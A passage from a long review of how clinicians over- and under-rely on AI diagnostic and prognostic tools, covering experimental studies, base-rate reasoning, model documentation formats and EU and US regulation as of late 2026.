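This clinician gets 910 patients right with the tool, compared with 750 unaided and 900 for the tool alone. Nobody with the same evidence could do better, but 56 of the clinician's errors still count as over-reliance under the usual definition, and 9 count as under-reliance. If the clinician stopped following the tool on difficult patients, they would avoid those 56 errors but make 216 others.

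The clinician would be over-relying on the tool if they also followed it on the easier patients. They disagree with the tool on 28 of these patients, and the tool is right on only 9. Following it would be a mistake in all 28 cases, even the 9 where it happened to be right. Good and bad decisions can therefore fall in any of the table's four cells.

### What a study has to measure

Some common measures describe only how much people rely on a tool. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists one called the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their answer to match the AI's. A high switch fraction could mean that people accept the AI's answers too readily, or that they have good reason to accept them.

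Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, say that a study must also record the user's own answer before the advice, the advice itself and the correct answer. It also needs a benchmark, which is how well a rational user would do by choosing between their own answer and the AI's in each case. Guo and colleagues define over-reliance as following the AI in a larger share of disagreements than the rational user would. In the example above, the rational share is 272 out of 300, or 91%.

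A clinician could match that 91% and still do badly by following the tool in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call the resulting harm "discrimination loss", as distinct from "reliance loss", which comes from following the tool too often or too rarely overall. If the clinician in the example followed the tool in a random 91% of disagreements, they would get about 24 more patients wrong. Their overall rate would still be 91%, but they would be over-relying on the tool for some easier patients and under-relying on it for some difficult ones. So researchers also need to know how sure the clinician was about each patient.

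In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages it had cited from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

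When physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Chanda and colleagues conclude that a citation can make a wrong answer look verified.

But following an apparently supported answer was usually the better choice. Among those answers, the model alone was right in 121 cases and the physician alone in 23. Among answers without apparent support, the model alone was right in 50 cases and the physician alone in 25, yet physicians switched to the right answer in only 17 of those 50. On these figures, under-reliance on the unsupported answers looks like the bigger problem. Both conclusions are tentative because the numbers are small and the researchers didn't ask physicians how sure they were.

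Some of the 15 physicians' decisions to give up a right answer for an apparently supported wrong one were probably still over-reliance. No source can truly support a wrong answer, as Chanda and colleagues point out, so a passage may have been about the right disease without settling the question. A physician who read it closely could have noticed. The experiment used Llama-4 Scout, a model well behind GPT-5 on the paper's own test of recent case reports. A better model would be wrong less often, which would make following it more reasonable, though perhaps also make its remaining errors harder to spot. (In a trial of erroneous ChatGPT advice, the advice lowered physicians' accuracy.)

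### Wrong advice from a person or a machine

Many authors call over-reliance "automation bias", which suggests that people defer to machines in a way they wouldn't to other people. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this in *Do as AI say*. They asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. They described both sources as performing as well as experts.

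Radiologists did 40% better with correct advice than with incorrect advice, and the other physicians did 38% better. Whether the advice was labelled as coming from AI made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but this didn't affect how much they relied on it.

The experiment can't show how much of this was over-reliance. Gaube and colleagues had no group without advice and didn't ask physicians for a diagnosis before showing them the advice, so some who agreed with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. An emergency physician also has good reason to defer to a source that reads X-rays as well as an expert. And the scoring exaggerates the effect, because agreeing with the advice counted as correct only when the advice was right. A physician who accepted 70% of the suggestions without looking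 at the X-rays would have scored 70% on right advice and 30% on wrong advice.

These problems affect both groups equally, so they don't distort the comparison between labels. That comparison suggests that much of what researchers call automation bias is a general readiness to agree with advice that sounds competent. But other experiments with labels have had different results. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* used the same materials with only correct advice, and physicians were more accurate when they thought it came from AI, but the Danish physicians discounted a result labelled as AI. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* reports that research on advice in general is just as divided, with some studies finding that people prefer algorithms, some that they avoid them, and some no difference.

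So little evidence supports the idea that clinicians have a fixed tendency to defer to machines. Automation may still differ from human advice because of how people use it. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and can then discuss it, whereas a tool may present its answer first and allow no discussion. Language models do allow discussion. A tool can also repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

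### When outcomes contradict the tool

Clinicians may find out later whether a tool was right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested whether physicians learn from such feedback. They recruited 223 physicians online for two experiments and asked each to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because both groups responded identically to the drug.

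In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug did nothing. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment | AI's label | Share given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
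|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works | Less sensitive | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Drug does nothing | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug does nothing | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians failed to learn that the labels meant nothing and, in the second experiment, that the drug didn't work. The labels did harm even when the drug worked. The average physician withheld it from about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients, and about seven of those didn't recover but would have with the drug.

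It was reasonable for physicians to follow the labels at first, but it is harder to say whether it was reasonable to keep believing them, because the physicians' own treatment choices obscured the evidence. In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 others. With numbers this small, chance alone would make the recovery rates of the two treated groups differ by 15 percentage points or more about 30% of the time. A physician who began by trusting the labels therefore couldn't rule out a modest difference between the groups. Physicians also saw more of the "highly sensitive" patients recover, about 65% compared with 48%, but only because they had treated more of them. This made the labels appear accurate, much like the prediction that led doctors to stop radiotherapy for fast-growing tumours.

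The mistake about the useless drug is clearer. The average physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, and the same share of each group recovered, which makes a benefit of 50 points very unlikely. But the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, matching the recovery rate among treated patients. Perhaps many physicians judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered, without comparing them with untreated patients. People also come to believe in useless treatments without any AI, especially when most patients recover anyway. The experiments had no group without labels, so the researchers can't tell how much the AI contributed to this belief.

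Because the disease was invented, physicians also lacked the knowledge they would normally use to question a tool. The researchers didn't tell them whether the classifier had been validated. They accept that physicians probably assumed it had, and that following it may have been "contextually appropriate deference". Physicians treating a familiar disease could compare the labels with trial results and their own past patients. But real patients recover slowly and for many reasons, so physicians would find it harder to learn from outcomes than they did in this study.

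### Mistaking reliability for probability

Base-rate neglect is ignoring how common something is in general when judging a particular case. A physician who forgets how many patients recover without a drug makes a similar mistake. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues argue in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that base-rate neglect explains many instances of over-reliance. In their account, the user mistakes the tool's general reliability for the probability that this particular answer is right. The clinician who took a sensitivity of 81% for the probability of a urinary infection made this error. Someone who assumes a 50% chance before seeing the result can make the same mistake, since a positive result from a tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity would then raise that chance to 90%.

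This account fits a definition of over-reliance based on evidence, because it treats over-reliance as a fault in reasoning and applies even when nobody can check the answer.

The mistake is largest for rare diseases. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues explain the standard example, mammography, in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025). Suppose 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer will test positive, but so will 99 of the 990 without it. A woman who tests positive therefore has about a 7.5% chance of having cancer, not 80%.

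Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, infer from their account that making an AI more accurate may worsen over-reliance. A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a disease affects 1% of the people tested, and a clinician would treat once the probability of disease reaches 85%, but mistakes a tool's sensitivity for the probability of disease after a positive result. The table compares four tools, each with a sensitivity equal to its specificity.

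| Sensitivity and specificity | Probability the clinician believes | Actual probability | Healthy people treated, per 1,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 8% | 99 |
| 99% | 99% | 50% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 91% | 1 |

With the weakest tool, the clinician treats nobody, which is the right decision for the wrong reason. The 90% tool is better, but it raises the clinician's belief past the treatment threshold, so 99 healthy people receive a treatment they don't need. Each further improvement reduces the harm, and with the best tool the clinician is right to treat.

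Better accuracy can therefore make things worse when it leads users to start acting on a tool. This doesn't always happen. If the clinician's threshold were 60%, they would act on all four tools, and every improvement would reduce the number of healthy people treated. Greater accuracy might also make users check less carefully, but the calculation doesn't include that.

Base-rate neglect can't explain everything clinicians do with AI. It means giving too little weight to what one believed before seeing the output, but the radiologists who used CheXpert gave their prior beliefs too much weight, and the Danish physicians interpreted a dipstick result almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Whether it is a mistake to start from a reported figure also depends on the figure. If a developer reports the positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct) among similar patients,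 a clinician can reasonably start from it because it already accounts for the base rate.

An AI tool can reinforce people's neglect of base rates if its training data misrepresent how common diseases are. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 members of the public to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of their AI had learned from data with far too many dengue cases. The researchers found signs that this bias and the participants' neglect of base rates made each other worse. Clinicians who know how rare dengue is in their area might be less swayed by such a tool.

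### Which users are most exposed

In several experiments, less experienced clinicians followed wrong advice more often. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
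|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students were the most likely to follow wrong AI advice about ear infections, followed by the least experienced physicians.

This doesn't prove that inexperienced clinicians over-rely more, because they have better reasons to defer. A clinician who is right 70% of the time should follow a tool that is right 90% of the time, and will make some of its errors as a result. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites evidence that junior doctors gain the most from correct AI advice and are the most easily misled by incorrect advice. In the mammography experiment, much of the deference was probably excessive, since the suggestions were right for only 70% of the last 40 mammograms,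 but the radiologists had some reason to trust them after seeing ten good suggestions in a row.

Experts are more prone to under-reliance. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of examinations for Barrett's oesophagus (a condition that can lead to cancer), experts were less likely than non-experts to correct their mistakes when the AI made a correct suggestion.

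The pattern is less consistent across the wider literature. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 10 of which examined whether expertise affected how clinicians responded to AI advice. Five found that experts agreed with the AI less often, and five found no clear relationship. Two studies did report that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

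There is less evidence about certainty. One study in Jackson and colleagues' review found that more self-confident clinicians were less likely to follow wrong advice. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians who were more certain of their first diagnosis were less likely to change it. But they changed it almost as often without suggestions (47%) as with them (50%), so the finding may have little to do with reliance on a tool. Under Bayes' rule, people should also be more open to advice when they are unsure, and certainty protects patients only if the clinician is usually right when certain.

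In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified 24 skin lesions before and after seeing advice from an AI described to them as 80% accurate. Those who trusted the AI more adopted more of its correct answers, but also gave up more of their own correct answers when it was wrong. Trust thus increased their reliance on the AI without helping them tell good advice from bad. Trust explained only about 6% of the variation in how far they moved towards the advice, and more experienced dermatologists relied on the AI slightly less.

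Hardly any of the dermatologists' errors came from trusting the AI too much. Unaided, they were correct on 63% of lesions, so an 80%-accurate AI should have changed many of their answers. But they switched to the correct answer in only 10% of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. In the 569 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time. Because they rarely changed their answers whether they were right or wrong, the 86% is weak evidence of good judgment, though it would count as such under the usual definition.

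Clinicians' stated trust in AI is often a poor predictor of what they do. Physicians' attitudes to AI and their views of the classifier's reliability didn't predict how they treated the patients with Lyndsay syndrome. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found no significant link between doctors' attitudes to AI and how closely they followed its recommended doses. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

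Over-reliance may also depend on the case rather than on a stable tendency in some users. Gaube and colleagues call 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians in their study "susceptible" because they gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice. These figures are only slightly higher than chance would produce if everyone in each group were equally susceptible. Radiologists accepted about half of the wrong suggestions, so about 25% would have accepted both by chance. The other physicians accepted about 62%, which would give about 39%. Mikhaylova and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment on forensic decisions also suggests that over-reliance may arise case by case.

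If so, hospitals might do better to identify risky cases than risky users. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice made a particularly large difference on two X-rays where the abnormality was in a place readers often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of a lung.

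## Documentation: what users would need to be told, and whether telling them works

Clinicians could recognise more of these risky cases if someone told them beforehand where a tool tends to fail. This is one purpose of documentation, which a provider can write once and give to every user. The argument that it improves decisions has four premises:

1. Clinicians make wrong decisions with a tool because they hold false beliefs about it.
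2. The provider knows the relevant facts and states them.
3. Clinicians read the facts, understand them and remember them.
4. Clinicians apply the facts correctly to the patient in front of them.

Documentation should improve decisions if false beliefs about a tool cause errors, the document contains the facts that correct them, and clinicians remember those facts and apply them correctly. But each condition may hold only some of the time, so the benefit shrinks at each step. Suppose clinicians make 100 wrong decisions with a tool, 60 of them because of false beliefs about it. If the document contains the correcting fact in 70% of those 60 cases, clinicians remember it in half of those cases, and they apply it correctly 60% of the time when they remember it, the document would prevent about 13 of the 100 errors. These figures are invented to illustrate how an accurate document could change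 very little.

### Whether false beliefs cause the errors

False beliefs explain only some of the errors in the experiments described so far. The Danish physicians who ignored the AI probably didn't believe its stated accuracy, but physicians who knew that the AI had already used the dipstick still didn't take this into account. Some of the radiologists may have overestimated their own accuracy, which documentation about a tool can't correct.

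Documentation seems more likely to help when clinicians have been told nothing about a tool and have to guess. The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* did not know whether anyone had validated the classifier. A line describing it as experimental might have encouraged them to be more careful, but the study had no group that saw such a line.

Some clinicians ask for this kind of information. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, one doctor wanted to know the tool's sensitivity and specificity, and what standard the developers had compared it with. Another had learned at a briefing that the sensitivity was high, and concluded that an X-ray the tool reported as normal was probably normal. That inference is sound because a highly sensitive test misses few cases. This is only one doctor's account, but it shows that a clinician can be told about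 a tool's accuracy and reason correctly from it.

### What a useful document would contain

The document should supply the facts that clinicians are most likely to get wrong and that would change a decision.

For a treatment-naive prognostic model, one such fact is how doctors treated the patients in the training data. In the anticoagulant example, learning this was enough to reverse the decision. The document should also explain how doctors chose whom to treat, since this affects how far the prediction understates the risk without treatment. If the tool lets users switch a treatment on and off, they need to know whether the change in the prediction estimates the treatment's effect.

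Clinicians also need to know which evidence they and the tool both use. A list of inputs is enough to show that a urinary infection tool has already used the dipstick result. But a radiologist using an image classifier needs to know how often the classifier is right when radiologists are wrong, and how often both make the same mistake.

The accuracy figures should let clinicians work out how far to change their estimate after a positive output and after a negative one. The AUC, which developers often report, isn't enough for this. The urinary infection tool has a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 58%. A second tool with those two figures swapped would have the same AUC, about 0.70, because the AUC of a tool that answers only yes or no is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. But if a clinician initially puts the probability of infection at 40%, a positive result should raise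 it to 56% with the first tool and 67% with the second. If the treatment threshold is 60%, only the second tool's positive result would justify prescribing.

The accuracy figures should also come from patients like the clinician's own. This matters most for the positive predictive value, which is easy to use but depends on how common the condition is. For the first tool, it is 66% where half the patients have an infection and 33% where a fifth do.

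Providers don't always know these things. They can easily list a tool's inputs. They can usually report past treatment if the training records include it, though the records may not show when patients started or stopped a drug. Measuring accuracy in comparable patients may require a test in each hospital. Providers are least likely to know how often the tool and clinicians make the same mistakes, because finding out would require a study like Agarwal and colleagues', in which both assess the same patients.

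### Model cards, labels and TRIPOD+AI

The best-known format is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It is a short document with headings for intended use, training data, test data and performance in different groups of people. It is meant for machine-learning models of any kind, not just medical ones, so it has no heading for treatment.

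Sendak, Gao and colleagues adapted the idea for clinicians in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (2020). Their one-page label resembles the information sheet that comes with a medicine. It describes the model's output, target population and input data, and includes directions for use and warnings. It also gives the positive predictive value next to the prevalence of the condition, which helps clinicians judge whether the figure applies to their own patients. The label has no heading for past treatment either.

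TRIPOD+AI (2024), a checklist for research papers about prediction models, does cover treatment. Authors should report which treatments the patients received and how they handled those treatments when developing or evaluating the model. The clinician in the anticoagulant example lacked this information. But authors can satisfy the item with a sentence in a paper's methods section, which a clinician using the tool may never read unless someone copies it into the label.

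None of these formats requires providers to report how often the tool and clinicians make the same mistakes. Adding facts would make a label longer, and different readers need different information. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) makes this point about patients, whose idea of enough transparency rarely matches what a model card provides. Kim and colleagues cite a proposal for layered cards, which give each kind of reader a different level of detail. For clinicians, the top layer could contain only the facts that might change a decision.

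### What the law requires at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act has four articles about informing and preparing users, but only Article 4, on AI literacy, applies so far. It covers providers and "deployers", the Act's term for those who use an AI system in their work, such as hospitals. It originally required them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, weakened this duty, so they must now only take measures that support the development of AI literacy and needn't "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The measures must take account of the context in which staff use the system, but a hospital could probably comply without teaching anyone how a particular model's past patients had been treated.

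The other three articles apply to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale:

- **Article 13** requires providers to supply clear instructions, as the European Commission's *Article 13* summarises it, so that deployers can understand and properly use the output. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups, its input data and other relevant information about its training data.
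- **Article 14** requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias and decide not to follow it.
- **Article 26** requires deployers to follow the instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

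These three articles will apply to AI medical devices from 2 August 2028, and to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, from 2 December 2027. The amendment postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. By October 2026, only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

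Even then, many tools may be exempt from these duties. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its provider significantly changes its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit Articles 13 and 14, among others, for products whose own safety laws offer equivalent protection. The Commission must specify any such cases by 2 August 2027. This power doesn't cover Article 26, so a hospital could still have to provide competent oversight even if the provider had to give it less information.

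In the United States, the health department's HTI-1 rule (2024) requires developers of certified electronic health records to give users access to a list of "source attributes" for any predictive tool they supply. These include how the developer selected patients for the training data, whether the tool uses characteristics such as race or age, and how well it performed in tests. In December 2025 the department proposed removing this requirement, so hospitals may lose this access.

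The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a less direct approach. To be exempt from medical-device regulation, software must let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's 2022 guidance, revised in 2026, suggested that developers could do this by describing the software's inputs, its logic, the data behind it and any validation results. The guidance is not binding, and software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exemption.

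The table compares what these formats and rules would tell a clinician about the facts that matter.

| Source | Past treatment | Inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | No heading | General description | By group; developer chooses the measures |
| Model facts label | No heading | Type and source of data | Includes positive predictive value and prevalence |
| TRIPOD+AI | Yes | Yes | Overall and in key groups; authors choose the measures |
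| AI Act, Article 13 | Only if the provider considers it relevant | Where appropriate | Yes; provider chooses the measures |
| US source attributes | Not named | Certain personal characteristics | Test results; developer chooses the measures |
| FDA guidance of 2022 | Not named | Recommended | Validation results recommended |

A provider could therefore comply with any of these laws and still leave out how doctors treated past patients. Article 13 probably offers the best chance of obtaining that information, because a regulator or hospital could argue that past treatment is relevant information about a prognostic model's training data. But the article only requires the provider to give the instructions to the hospital, as the deployer. It doesn't require the hospital to pass them on to the clinician who sees the output.

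### What physicians did with facts about a cancer model

In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) gave facts about a model, in stages, to 32 physicians at two US academic institutions and recorded whether the physicians changed their decisions. Half were residents in internal medicine, and the rest were blood and cancer specialists, most of them still in training. Each read 12 versions of a case about a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells in the bone marrow. The versions differed in his general fitness, kidney disease, lung disease and genetic risk.

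For each version, the physicians chose between two unnamed treatments, "red" and "blue", and rated their confidence. They chose again each time they learned something new:

1. They saw the results of a randomised trial, which always showed longer survival with red and similar side effects. A banner told them whether this patient would have qualified for the trial.
2. They saw a machine-learning model's predictions for this patient under each treatment.
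3. They read whether the model's training data included patients like this one, and how well the model had performed in an external validation.
4. In three of the versions, they also read whether the model had passed a further check, which compared its results with the trial's.

The researchers had invented all the data, though they based the trial loosely on a real one. When the model agreed with the trial and both covered patients like this one, all 32 physicians chose red. When the model disagreed with the trial, many changed their choice at the second stage, before they had read anything about the model's quality:

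| Model's prediction for the patient | Trial and training data both cover such patients | Only the training data do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red prolongs survival but has worse side effects | 28% | 38% | – |
| Red doesn't prolong survival; side effects similar | 66% | 56% | 72% |
| Red doesn't prolong survival and has worse side effects | 88% | 72% | – |

(The two gaps are versions in which the model predicted worse side effects with blue instead.)

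Hussain and colleagues interpret this as a tendency towards automation bias. The physicians did rely on a model they knew almost nothing about, but it's less clear that they were wrong to. A trial's result is an average, and a treatment can work on average without working for everyone. If a quarter of the trial's patients had high genetic risk and gained nothing from red, while the others each gained 12 months, the average gain would be nine months, and a model that predicted no gain for a high-risk patient would also be right. The display encouraged this reading by labelling the trial's results "Population Level" and the model's "Patient Level". No version had a correct answer, so the study can't show how many of the changes were mistakes.

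Physicians' confidence, and their ratings of the model's reliability, generally rose when they learned that the training data included patients like theirs and fell when they learned that it didn't. Their choices changed less. In the version where 72% had switched to blue, only 3 of the 32 changed their choice again after learning that the model had not been trained on similar patients.

That looks like a failure to apply a relevant fact, but physicians had little reason to go back to red either, because this patient wouldn't have qualified for the trial. They had also been told that the model performed well in its external validation, which pointed in the opposite direction from that fact. In an interview afterwards, one physician treated the missing patients as a "disclaimer" that mattered little given the model's good performance. But good performance in other patients is weak evidence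 about a patient unlike them. Accuracy figures therefore need to come from comparable patients, and readers can combine strengths and weaknesses badly when a document lists them separately.

The same physician said of the admission, "It gives me more confidence because it's being honest about it." The admission should have lowered confidence in the prediction, even though candour may be a good sign about a provider in general. Only six physicians gave interviews, so nobody knows how common this reaction is.

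In another version, the model predicted no survival benefit from red but worse side effects with blue. After learning that its training data again included no similar patients, 28% of physicians changed their choice, and the group ended up evenly split. This split doesn't mean the information did harm, because physicians who learn that a tool is uninformative for a patient should go back to their own beliefs and values, which differ. Accurate documentation can therefore make clinicians disagree more.

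### Acting on a check without understanding it

Hussain and colleagues call the further check in the myeloma study a replication experiment. Researchers select patients from ordinary records who resemble those in a trial, and see whether the model's results for them match the trial's. This check is the most relevant to past treatment because it can reveal whether a model's results reflect doctors' choices rather than the treatments' effects.

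The physicians became more confident in their treatment and rated the model as more reliable when they read that it had passed, and both ratings fell when they read that it had failed. These changes were statistically significant in only one of the three versions. At the end, the researchers asked the physicians to describe the check in their own words, and 20 of the 32 were unsure or got it wrong. The question covered only this check, so it doesn't show how well they remembered the simpler facts about training data and performance.

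People can reasonably act on a test result without understanding the test. Most doctors prescribe drugs without being able to describe every statistical method behind their approval. But someone who doesn't understand a test can't tell when it stops being relevant. In the one version where the result significantly changed the ratings, the patient was too unwell to have qualified for the trial. Testing the model against that trial mostly shows whether it works for fitter patients, so the result should have counted for less with this patient than physicians may have assumed.

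The conditions were also unusually favourable. Moments before asking for a decision, the researchers told physicians whether the trial and the training data applied to each patient. Doctors would normally have to work this out for themselves. However, the physicians rated their comfort with machine learning at only 2.2 out of 5 on average, and more experienced users might have understood more. Hussain and colleagues don't expect individual clinicians to appraise every model. They suggest that regulators screen models first, and that displays warn users when a patient is unlike those in the training data.

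The study also had no group that made the same series of choices without being given the facts about quality, so some of the recovery in confidence at the third stage may have come from looking at the case again.

### Giving physicians a longer description

The survey of 420 US primary care physicians that Ryan and colleagues used to study disagreement with AI also tested documentation. Kim and colleagues report that each physician was randomly assigned to read either five or ten sentences about the tool. Both versions explained how the hospital used the tool, how to use it and which patient records it drew on. The longer version added where developers had built and trained it, what data they had used, and its AUC.

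The extra five sentences made no significant difference to physicians' confidence in their decision or to whether they thought the tool had improved care. The largest effect was a rise of 0.14 points, on a five-point scale, in agreement with "I am confident in this decision", and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The longer description also didn't significantly change whether physicians prescribed or referred. Kim and colleagues suggest that physicians who already have too much information may not benefit from more. In an earlier study by the same team, patients who read a slightly longer description did become more comfortable with a tool.

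This is good evidence that length alone doesn't make a description more helpful. It is weaker evidence against documentation in general, because the extra sentences mostly left out the facts that should change a decision. As the two urinary infection tools show, a physician can't tell from an AUC how to respond to a positive or negative output. The researchers also expected more information to raise confidence and used statistical tests that could detect only a rise. A document that revealed a serious weakness should lower confidence, but these tests would have counted that drop as no effect.

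More specific facts can change how physicians respond. The Danish physicians responded to the stated accuracy of the tests, though not to the overlap. An accuracy figure may be easier to use because it clearly indicates whether to trust the output more or less.

### A stated accuracy and a colour for each case

Documentation describes a model as a whole, so it can't identify the cases where the model is wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of a trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues, describes an attempt to solve this by combining a general fact with a signal for each case.

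The plan was to recruit 50 doctors in Pakistan, all with at least ten hours of training in using large language models. Each would assess six written cases alongside a diagnosis and advice from ChatGPT. The researchers would deliberately put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Half the doctors would see the recommendations alone. The other half would see two cues as well:

- ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, at the top of the panel.
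- A colour for each recommendation, based on how confident three language models were in it. Red meant that their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was higher but below 100%, and green that it was 100%.

Reviewers who didn't know which group each doctor was in would score the doctor's reasoning, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The registration predates recruitment, so it has no results on whether the cues worked.

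Every doctor sees either both cues or neither, so if doctors with the cues did better, the improvement could come from the accuracy figure, the colours or the combination. The researchers planned to compare results across colours, and a benefit found only in red cases would suggest that the colours were responsible. To confirm this, they would need two more groups, one shown only the accuracy figure and one shown only the colours.

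Only the accuracy figure is documentation. It is the same for every case, so it can make doctors more or less willing to follow ChatGPT overall but can't help them tell good advice from bad. In Guo and colleagues' terms, it could reduce reliance loss but not discrimination loss. It would also mislead doctors in this trial, where half of the advice is wrong. If ChatGPT's accuracy on standard datasets is 90%, a doctor who expects the same accuracy in the trial will trust the advice far too much.

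The colours could help doctors tell right recommendations from wrong ones, but their meaning depends on how common errors are. Suppose 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones are marked red. In the trial, where half the recommendations are wrong, a red one has a 20% chance of being right. If ChatGPT were right 90% of the time in practice, that chance would be 69%. A doctor who had learned in the trial to reject red recommendations would then often reject good advice. Errors that researchers insert may also be easier for other language models to detect than ChatGPT's own errors, so the colours could work better in the trial than in a clinic.

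Doctors might also respond more to the presence of a signal than to its quality. Chanda and colleagues suggest that confidence scores could work like the citations in their experiment, by looking like evidence and taking the place of checking.

### Whether decisions improve

Reducing over-reliance on AI advice doesn't necessarily improve decisions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from images, with help from a language model. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model was uncertain about, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but people generally became no better at knowing when to follow the advice. Some also became more confident after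 relying on it badly. The participants weren't clinicians, but a warning on a clinical tool could fail in the same way, by making users more doubtful of right answers as well as wrong ones.

The results look better in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies. In 11 of them, clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Features such as confidence signals and feedback on the AI's performance seemed to help. But these successes don't show how often the same features fail, and some of the 11 studies also found over-reliance.

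The experiments with clinicians did not test whether telling them about past treatment improves their decisions, which is the test the case for documentation most needs. Neither the myeloma study nor Kim and colleagues' survey had correct answers, so they could not measure improvement. The Danish experiment used Bayes' rule as a standard, but it tested the effect of facts about accuracy and overlap, not past treatment.

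A better experiment could use the anticoagulant example. Researchers would first ask clinicians to estimate what share of the model's past patients took the drug, which would show how many hold a false belief. They would then randomly assign the clinicians to see one of three versions of the same 3% prediction. One group would see the prediction alone, the second would also read that 80% of past patients took the drug, and the third would also read that the patient's risk without treatment is about 5%. Afterwards, all the clinicians would try to recall what they had read.

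If clinicians who read the 80% figure then prescribed the drug correctly, documentation would have worked. If they had forgotten the figure, the provider should put it next to the prediction instead of in a separate document. If they remembered it but decided correctly only when someone did the calculation for them, the remaining problem would be an updating error, and the tool should display the result, 5%.

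## Training users before and during use

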